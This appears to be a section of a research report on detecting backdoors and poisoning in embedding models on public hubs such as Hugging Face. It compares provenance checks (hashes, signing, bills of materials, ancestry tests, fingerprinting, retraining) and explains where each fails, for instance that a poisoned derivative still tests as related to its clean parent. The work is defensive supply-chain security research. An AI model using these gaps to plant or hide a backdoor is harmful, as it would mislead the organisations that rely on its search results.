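Malware hidden in a model's weights is different from a weight backdoor. Düzgün cites *EvilModel* (2021), which stored a program in the least significant digits of a model's weights. A scanner could in principle search for the pieces of such a program, but a backdoored retriever contains no program to find. A cryptographic hash can confirm that two files are identical, but as Cornelißen notes, it can't show that they are harmless.

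Finding a backdoor in a model's weights requires running the model and studying the vectors it produces, as Wei and colleagues did with the published NeuBA models. Hugging Face and JFrog do not mention such a test in their descriptions of their file scanning. Even a hub that ran Wei's test might miss an attack such as CareAttack, which has no single target vector.

### Rare attacks or undetected ones

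The lack of reported cases could mean that nobody spreads backdoored embedding models, or that nobody notices them. How much it tells us depends on how likely someone is to discover such a model. If *N* backdoored models exist, and each has an independent probability *d* of discovery and public report, the chance of hearing about none of them is

$$P(\text{no reports})=(1-d)^N$$

Suppose public hubs host ten backdoored embedding models. If each has a 50% chance of discovery, the probability of no reports is about 0.1%, so the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there are fewer than ten. If the chance is only 1%, that probability rises to 90%, and the lack of reports would be almost no evidence. Even with 100 such models, a 1% chance of discovery for each would leave a 37% probability of no reports.

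The chance of detecting a careful backdoor is probably low, because a backdoor in a model's weights would not leave the traces that the known cases did. Pluto Security discovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account. It also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed the load. A backdoored retriever would use no extra computing power and send no data out. Its only symptom would be some bad search results, which users would probably mistake for ordinary errors.

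Backdoors with common triggers are easier to notice, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence against common triggers in popular models than against rare triggers in specialised ones.

Attackers' motives are a stronger argument that backdoored embedding models are rare. The attackers whose aims are known wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or computing power, which they can get within minutes using a malicious script. A backdoored embedding model only changes search results, and the attacker has to wait for someone to adopt it and may never learn who did. If a system indexes text from outsiders, an attacker can influence its answers more simply by planting a document.

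That argument applies to criminals who want quick money. Someone who wants a particular law firm or government office to miss certain documents has more reason to alter an embedding model, and would try much harder to hide the change. Weight backdoors are probably rare in ordinary cybercrime, but there is very little public information about targeted attacks.

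## Records, signatures and tests that show where a model came from

An organisation that cannot tell whether a model's weights hide a backdoor can still check where the weights came from. Such a check narrows down who could have planted a backdoor, but it does not show whether there is one. It also tends to settle only one question about the model's origin.

| Question | Possible checks | What the answer depends on |
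|---|---|---|
| Are these the bytes that the publisher released? | File hash, pinned revision | A correct hash from a trusted place |
| Who released them? | Verified account, signed commit, model signature | Knowing whose name to expect |
| Which model did they come from? | Declared parent, comparison of weights or behaviour | The publisher's honesty, or a copy of the suspected parent |
| What did the developer train on? | Inventory, released data and code | The publisher's honesty, or the means to retrain the model |

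### File hashes and pinned revisions

A user can compare the cryptographic hash of a downloaded checkpoint with the publisher's. A mismatch would expose a backdoor added after release, which a malware scanner would miss. But the user needs to get the correct hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the weights can usually replace a hash on the same page.

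Pinning a revision works similarly, because Hugging Face stores models in Git, which computes the identifier of each commit (a recorded change) from the files and their history. But a model's name can point to different weights over time. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that publishers had changed the weight files of 33% of 52,227 models, about 12 times each on average. Many of these changes were probably checkpoints saved during training.

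Pinning a revision protects only against later changes. Someone who pins a poisoned revision keeps using it even after the publisher uploads a clean replacement.

Few developers seem to write code that checks a model's origin. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading them could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of the models in use across more than 5,000 repositories. They also extracted recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files, and none of those patterns verified where the model came from.

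That result has two limits. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than others. A search for frequent patterns would miss checks that only a few projects make, or that a company makes once before serving the model from an internal server.

### Signed commits and verified organisations

A digital signature links data to a key. The publisher signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits and marks valid signatures as verified.

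Hardly anyone used this feature when researchers last counted. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute ordinary software. The table shows what share of items publishers signed in 2023 and how many of those signatures were valid.

| Site | Signed | Valid signatures among those | Signing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% | Mandatory |
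| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a built-in tool |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% | Optional until PyPI dropped it in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face (models) | 0.1% | 23.9% | Optional |

Of the 2.02 million commits in the Hugging Face sample, 1,240 had a signature, and only 296 of all commits (about one in 6,800) had a valid one. An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories. Only two verified organisations had any signed commits. These counts are at least about three years old, so the rates may have changed.

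Low signing rates are common where signing is optional. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of commits, excluding those made by bots or through the website, which GitHub signs automatically. Maven Central's rate suggests that requiring signatures works much better than making them optional, although more than a quarter of its signatures were invalid, mostly because of key problems.

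Hugging Face did not publish the public keys needed to check its users' signatures, and its engineers declined the researchers' request for them. Outsiders therefore had to trust the hub's own "verified" label. Someone who gained control of the hub might be able to falsify both the weights and the label.

The hub also marks some organisations as verified. This helps users avoid impostors like the fake OpenAI account, but the mark applies to the whole account. In 2023, any member with write access could modify every model their organisation owned. If that is still true of the sentence-transformers account, an intruder would need only one such member's login to modify models that make up half of all embedding downloads.

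### Signing a model with Sigstore

A newer method signs the model itself, so the signature still works after the files move to another site. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version of a signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The tool accepts any model format. Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, a free service that lets them log in instead of keeping a long-lived key.

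With Sigstore, signing and checking a model works like this:

1. The publisher runs the tool on the model's folder. The tool computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to the publisher's email address and expires within minutes.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.
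4. The publisher distributes the signature file with the model.
5. The user runs the tool on the downloaded model and enters the expected email address and identity provider. The tool recomputes the hashes and checks them, the signature and the certificate.

If anyone has changed a weight in the meantime, the last step fails. The user must also enter the right address. The example command in PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* specifies both a Gmail address and Google as the provider. An attacker could sign an altered model with their own Gmail account and put that address on the model's page. If a user copied the address from there, the check would succeed. The user therefore has to get the address from an independent source, such as the developer's website or paper.

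Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labeled "alpha" despite its version number. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the hubs' upload process, which could raise adoption far more than asking publishers to run a separate program. There appears to be no published count of models signed this way, including popular embedding models.

Suppose every publisher did sign. The table shows which routes for a poisoned model a user could then block by checking the signature.

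| How the poisoned model reaches the user | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An attacker registers an abandoned account name and uploads an altered copy | Fails, if the user expects the original publisher's identity |
| An intruder steals the publisher's Hugging Face password and replaces the weights | Fails, unless the intruder also controls the login used for signing |
| A stranger publishes a backdoored derivative and signs it | Succeeds |
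| An honest developer trains on poisoned web text and signs the result | Succeeds |
| An employee plants a backdoor before the company signs the release | Succeeds |

A valid signature on a backdoored model proves only who signed it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a successful check as confirmation that the model is exactly what its creators intended, but a creator may have intended the backdoor or may not know about it.

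Signatures can still help after someone discovers a backdoor. Investigators could search the public log for other models signed under the same identity, and companies could quickly find their copies of the affected files. Google expects signed records to automate much of this work.

### Inventories of models and training data

Software companies often keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for such lists, now have fields for AI models. Verma and Patel note in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that SPDX's AI fields cover a model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software dependencies. If BGE-M3 turned out to have a backdoor, a company with complete lists could look up which of its products used it or something derived from it.

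The information on Hugging Face is too thin for that. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated CycloneDX inventories for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an existing tool that scores each inventory from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score}=P\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\text{fields present}_i}{\text{fields total}_i}\,W_i$$

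The five categories have weights *W<sub>i</sub>* of 20, 20, 20, 30 and 10 points, and *P* reduces the total if important fields are missing. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

Even 54 points overstates how much the publishers documented, because every inventory earned the full 20 points for required fields that the tool fills in itself, such as the format's name and a serial number. The inventories averaged 19.5% of the available points in the category for the model's own documentation.

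| Information | Share of inventories that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a version-controlled repository | 58.7% |
| Names of datasets | 39.4% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zero in the last row is probably due more to the tool than to the publishers. The tool also recorded no evaluation metrics for any of the 97,940 models, although many model pages on the hub list them.

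Erfan and colleagues give no separate result for embedding models. Text-generation models made up 84% of their sample, and the other tasks they break down account for another 7%, so embedding models can be at most about 8%. Among models with a link to a paper, 65% named their datasets, compared with 35% of the rest. Most well-known embedding models have a paper, so they may name their datasets more often than average.

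The researchers created these inventories themselves, so the number 97,940 shows what a user can obtain automatically, not how many publishers provide an inventory. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that inventory tools commonly take their information from the model's page. If a publisher lies about the parent model there, the tool copies the lie into the inventory. Sharif writes in a proposal for an internet standard that neither CycloneDX nor SPDX verifies the recorded history cryptographically.

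Some research tools would provide stronger evidence. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which writes a signed inventory during training that includes model hashes and dataset details, and AICert, which ties the dataset hashes and training settings to a proof from the computer's hardware. Developers must run these tools during training, so the tools cannot document embedding models already in use. A correct dataset hash would not reveal data poisoning either. For E5, it would show that the model had learned from a certain file of web text, but not whether someone had planted training pairs in that file.

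### Testing for a parent model through its outputs

When a publisher doesn't declare a parent, or declares the wrong one, a tester can compare the models directly. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this by asking two language models to continue the same short random texts. They measure how often the models choose the same next token:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big]$$

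Here *f* is the suspected parent, *g* is the suspected child, and *x<sub>j</sub>* is one of *T* texts. The bracket equals 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they don't.

Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the tester needs other models as controls. Suppose a model agrees with its suspected parent on 600 of 1,000 texts and with the most similar control on 450. The difference is 6.7 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. If the numbers were 450 and 430, the difference would be only 0.9 standard errors, too small for the test to report a link. The model must agree with the suspected parent more than with any control, and the threshold is stricter when there are more controls.

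Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on two collections with over 600 models in total. With 3,000 texts per model, the method found 80 to 90% of the real links, and 90 to 95% of the links it reported were real. They got similar accuracy with 500 texts per model by choosing texts on which the known models disagreed.

The result depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported links were real in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, which a publisher of a poisoned derivative might do.

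Embedding models do not output a next token, so a tester could instead compare which passages two models rank first. The accuracy figures for language models would not apply to this test.

### Testing for a parent model through its weights

Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can examine its weights as well. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test for networks made of residual blocks, which include BERT and modern language models. Each block adds a correction to its input, and computes that correction with an "in" matrix followed by an "out" matrix. The test multiplies the two matrices to get a square matrix *M*, then removes a part that tends to look alike in all trained models:

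$$R=M-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

The trace, tr(*M*), is the sum of the diagonal entries, and *d* is the number of rows. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test then computes the cosine similarity between the remainders *R* of corresponding blocks in the two models and averages it over all blocks.

A made-up example with 2 × 2 matrices shows why the subtraction matters. Semicolons separate the rows.

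| Model | *M* | *R* | Similarity to the parent using *M* | Similarity to the parent using *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (3, 1; 0, 1) | (1, 1; 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned child | (3.1, 0.9; 0, 1.1) | (1, 0.9; 0, −1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated model | (2.5, −1; 1, 1.5) | (0.5, −1; 1, −0.5) | 0.74 | 0 |

The shared part causes less confusion in real models. The average similarity between independently trained copies of a small GPT-2 was 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it.

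Thakur and Khoury tested a score for whether one model descends from another on 52 pairs of simple networks and 45 pairs of small GPT-2 models. Every pair in which one model descended from the other by fine-tuning, pruning, compression or merging scored higher than every unrelated pair. Comparing the weights directly worked equally well in ordinary cases, but it did worse or failed when the researchers reordered or rescaled a network's internal units, which changes the weights without affecting what the model does. The new score stayed the same after these changes. It also correctly separated three published descendants of LLaMA-2 from seven models that shared its design but not its weights.

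These experiments are small, and none tested the ancestry of an embedding model. But the pattern the method relies on appears in BERT and Qwen2.5, so the method may work for both older and newer types of embedding model. It requires two models with the same number of layers and width, so it could not compare a six-layer MiniLM with a 12-layer one.

The closest results for encoders are less encouraging. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), which mainly studies image encoders, compared the vectors that models produce and found the correct parent for only four of eight derived checkpoints. The method easily traced compressed copies, but it matched models derived from one small image model to a different architecture.

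Another approach uses the order in which the parent model saw its training examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) explains that later examples partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones, so a derived language model's behaviour should correlate with that order. The tester needs the parent's training record, which few publishers of embedding models would probably supply.

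### A poisoned copy and its clean parent

A good match with a trusted parent is no evidence that a derivative is clean. Someone who poisons BGE-M3 normally starts from the real model, so a correct test of ancestry would report that the poisoned copy is related to the original. CareAttack, for example, left nearly all of the weights unchanged.

The tests may not show which copy came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever copy is treated as the original, and the tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) cannot distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor. An investigator would need upload dates or old copies of the files to establish the order.

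A finding that two models are unrelated can also mislead, because a copy can learn a backdoor from the original's vectors alone, as the EmbMarker watermark showed. Thakur and Khoury treat a student model trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, however closely it imitates the teacher's outputs. By that definition, EmbeddingGemma 2 would be unrelated to Gemini Embedding 2, whose vectors it learned to match.

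Ancestry tests are more useful for tracing a poisoned model's spread once someone has found it. An organisation could then compare all its checkpoints with that model and find derivatives that their publishers never declared.

A user can check a converted copy by repeating the conversion. The Xenova version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is supposed to be the same model in another format. Anyone can convert the original with the same software and settings and compare the resulting weights with those in the Xenova copy. Small rounding differences would be normal, but a pattern of larger changes would need an explanation. This check does not work for a fine-tuned derivative, because its weights are supposed to differ from the parent's.

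### Identifying the retriever inside a closed system

Customers of an online service cannot examine its model's weights, but they can send it queries. They could use the fingerprinting method of Garra and colleagues to check whether the service runs the embedding model it advertises.

The number of questions needed to identify a model depends on what the service displays. When the service ranked the passages, 20 ordinary questions and the top two results for each identified every model correctly. When it showed the passages in no particular order, 20 unrelated questions succeeded at most 58% of the time. Questions about a single subject, Harry Potter, raised this to about 95% with five visible passages, because such questions match many similar passages and models differ in which ones they rank highest.

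When the researchers could see only the written answer, they sent 190 specially constructed queries, ten for each of the 19 models they had prepared for. In a realistic installation of OpenWebUI, this gave the right result for 44 of 53 models, or 83%. The main obstacle was that OpenWebUI uses a language model to rewrite questions before searching. An extra program that re-sorted the retrieved passages made little difference.

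Some errors involved closely related models. The method that uses constructed queries misidentified the first version of Nomic's embedding model as version 1.5. It also misidentified a GTE model as a BGE model, and the reason for this second error is unknown.

Garra and colleagues did not include a poisoned copy in their main experiments, but the likely results can be inferred from their matching rules. When passages are visible, the test that uses ordinary questions accepts a candidate only if all 20 result lists match exactly, so a poisoned copy that ranks a few ordinary passages differently could come back as "unknown". The customer would then know that the service is not running the advertised weights, but a harmless fine-tuned model would give the same result. A poisoned copy that leaves clean vectors almost unchanged would pass as the original. The test that uses only written answers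 requires just half of a candidate's queries to succeed, so it would probably miss larger changes too.

### Retraining an open model

If a developer releases the data and the code, a sceptical user can retrain the model. Verma and Patel recommend reproducible training for all open models. Nomic Embed is the best candidate among embedding models because its data and code are public.

Its contrastive pretraining took 672 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The same stage took 3,072 GPU-hours for the largest E5 model, though on a different type of chip. Neither figure includes training the underlying general encoder, preparing the data or the final fine-tuning. A large company could easily afford this work, but a museum would be unlikely to attempt it.

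The new weights would probably not match the published ones bit for bit. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. In the 32-bit format common in machine learning, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of addition can vary between runs, chips and software versions. The differences grow over thousands of updates. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but a user would then need the same hardware, software and random seeds to reproduce the weights.

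Without identical weights, hashes cannot confirm that the published model came from the published recipe. The user could compare benchmark scores, but a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. A better test would be to compare the two models' vectors for millions of words and phrases, since the models might disagree unusually strongly on a trigger. This would work only if the trigger was among the texts tried.

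A simpler benefit of retraining is that the user can run the new model instead of the published weights. This avoids any backdoor that the publisher or an intruder planted after the data was ready. It does not protect against poisoned pairs in the data, or against a backdoor in the general encoder if the user starts from the same one. To rule out interference through gte-base, a Nomic Embed user would also have to repeat the filtering and the choice of hard negatives with another model.

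### What official and industry guidance asks for

In its 2024 guide to secure development for generative AI, the US standards agency NIST advises organisations to verify the integrity and provenance of models they acquire. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends signatures and file hashes in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The list also has an entry on vectors and embeddings, but that entry mainly covers leaks, access rights and poisoned documents.

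The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be protected, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, which would include an embedding model. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could therefore have to guard against a poisoned embedding model, but a museum with a visitor chatbot normally would not. The Act's duties for general-purpose models are less likely to apply to embedding models, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate text, speech, images or video as a criterion for such models.

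Industry has concentrated on signing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats signatures as a step towards tamper-proof records about a model. Research on secure RAG has paid more attention to documents. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, four of the 56 papers on defences mainly concern integrity and provenance, and they apply these ideas to the collection being searched.

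Recommendations may change little unless hubs enforce them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found no discernible effect on signing rates from the 2020 SolarWinds hack, one of the largest attacks on a software supplier, or from the US executive order and NIST guidance that followed.

### Checking all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The most popular embedding model shows how far a careful user can get.

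| Question | What the user can consult | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the published bytes? | The commit history, the hash of the weight file and older copies on other machines | Yes, for a chosen revision |
| Who published them? | The sentence-transformers account, which the software's documentation also recommends | The account is clear, but not necessarily the person |
| Which model did they come from? | The declared parent, a six-layer MiniLM | Declared, and possible to test |
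| What did the developers train on? | A list of datasets with sizes, and the number of training steps | Only in part |
| Do the weights contain a backdoor? | None of these records | Unknown |

The user could compare the weight file's hash before and after the repository's June 2026 update to see whether the update changed the weights. If the hashes differ, a company that indexed its documents before the update should keep using the old revision until the publisher explains the change.

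To check the declared parent, the user could try Thakur and Khoury's test on the model and the six-layer MiniLM, if the two have the same width. A positive result would support the publisher's account of the model's origin, but it would not show whether MiniLM itself was clean. A poisoned version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 should also test positive.

The training data is the hardest part to check. Training used only a small part of the listed pairs, and without a record of which ones it used, nobody can tell whether a suspicious Reddit post influenced the model. The data may also have changed since training, and nobody can check this unless someone kept the original files and their hashes.

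A law firm that downloads a new Spanish derivative of BGE-M3 would learn less from the same checks. It can pin the revision and confirm that the weights resemble BGE-M3's, but it may have only the publisher's word about who they are and what data they used for fine-tuning.
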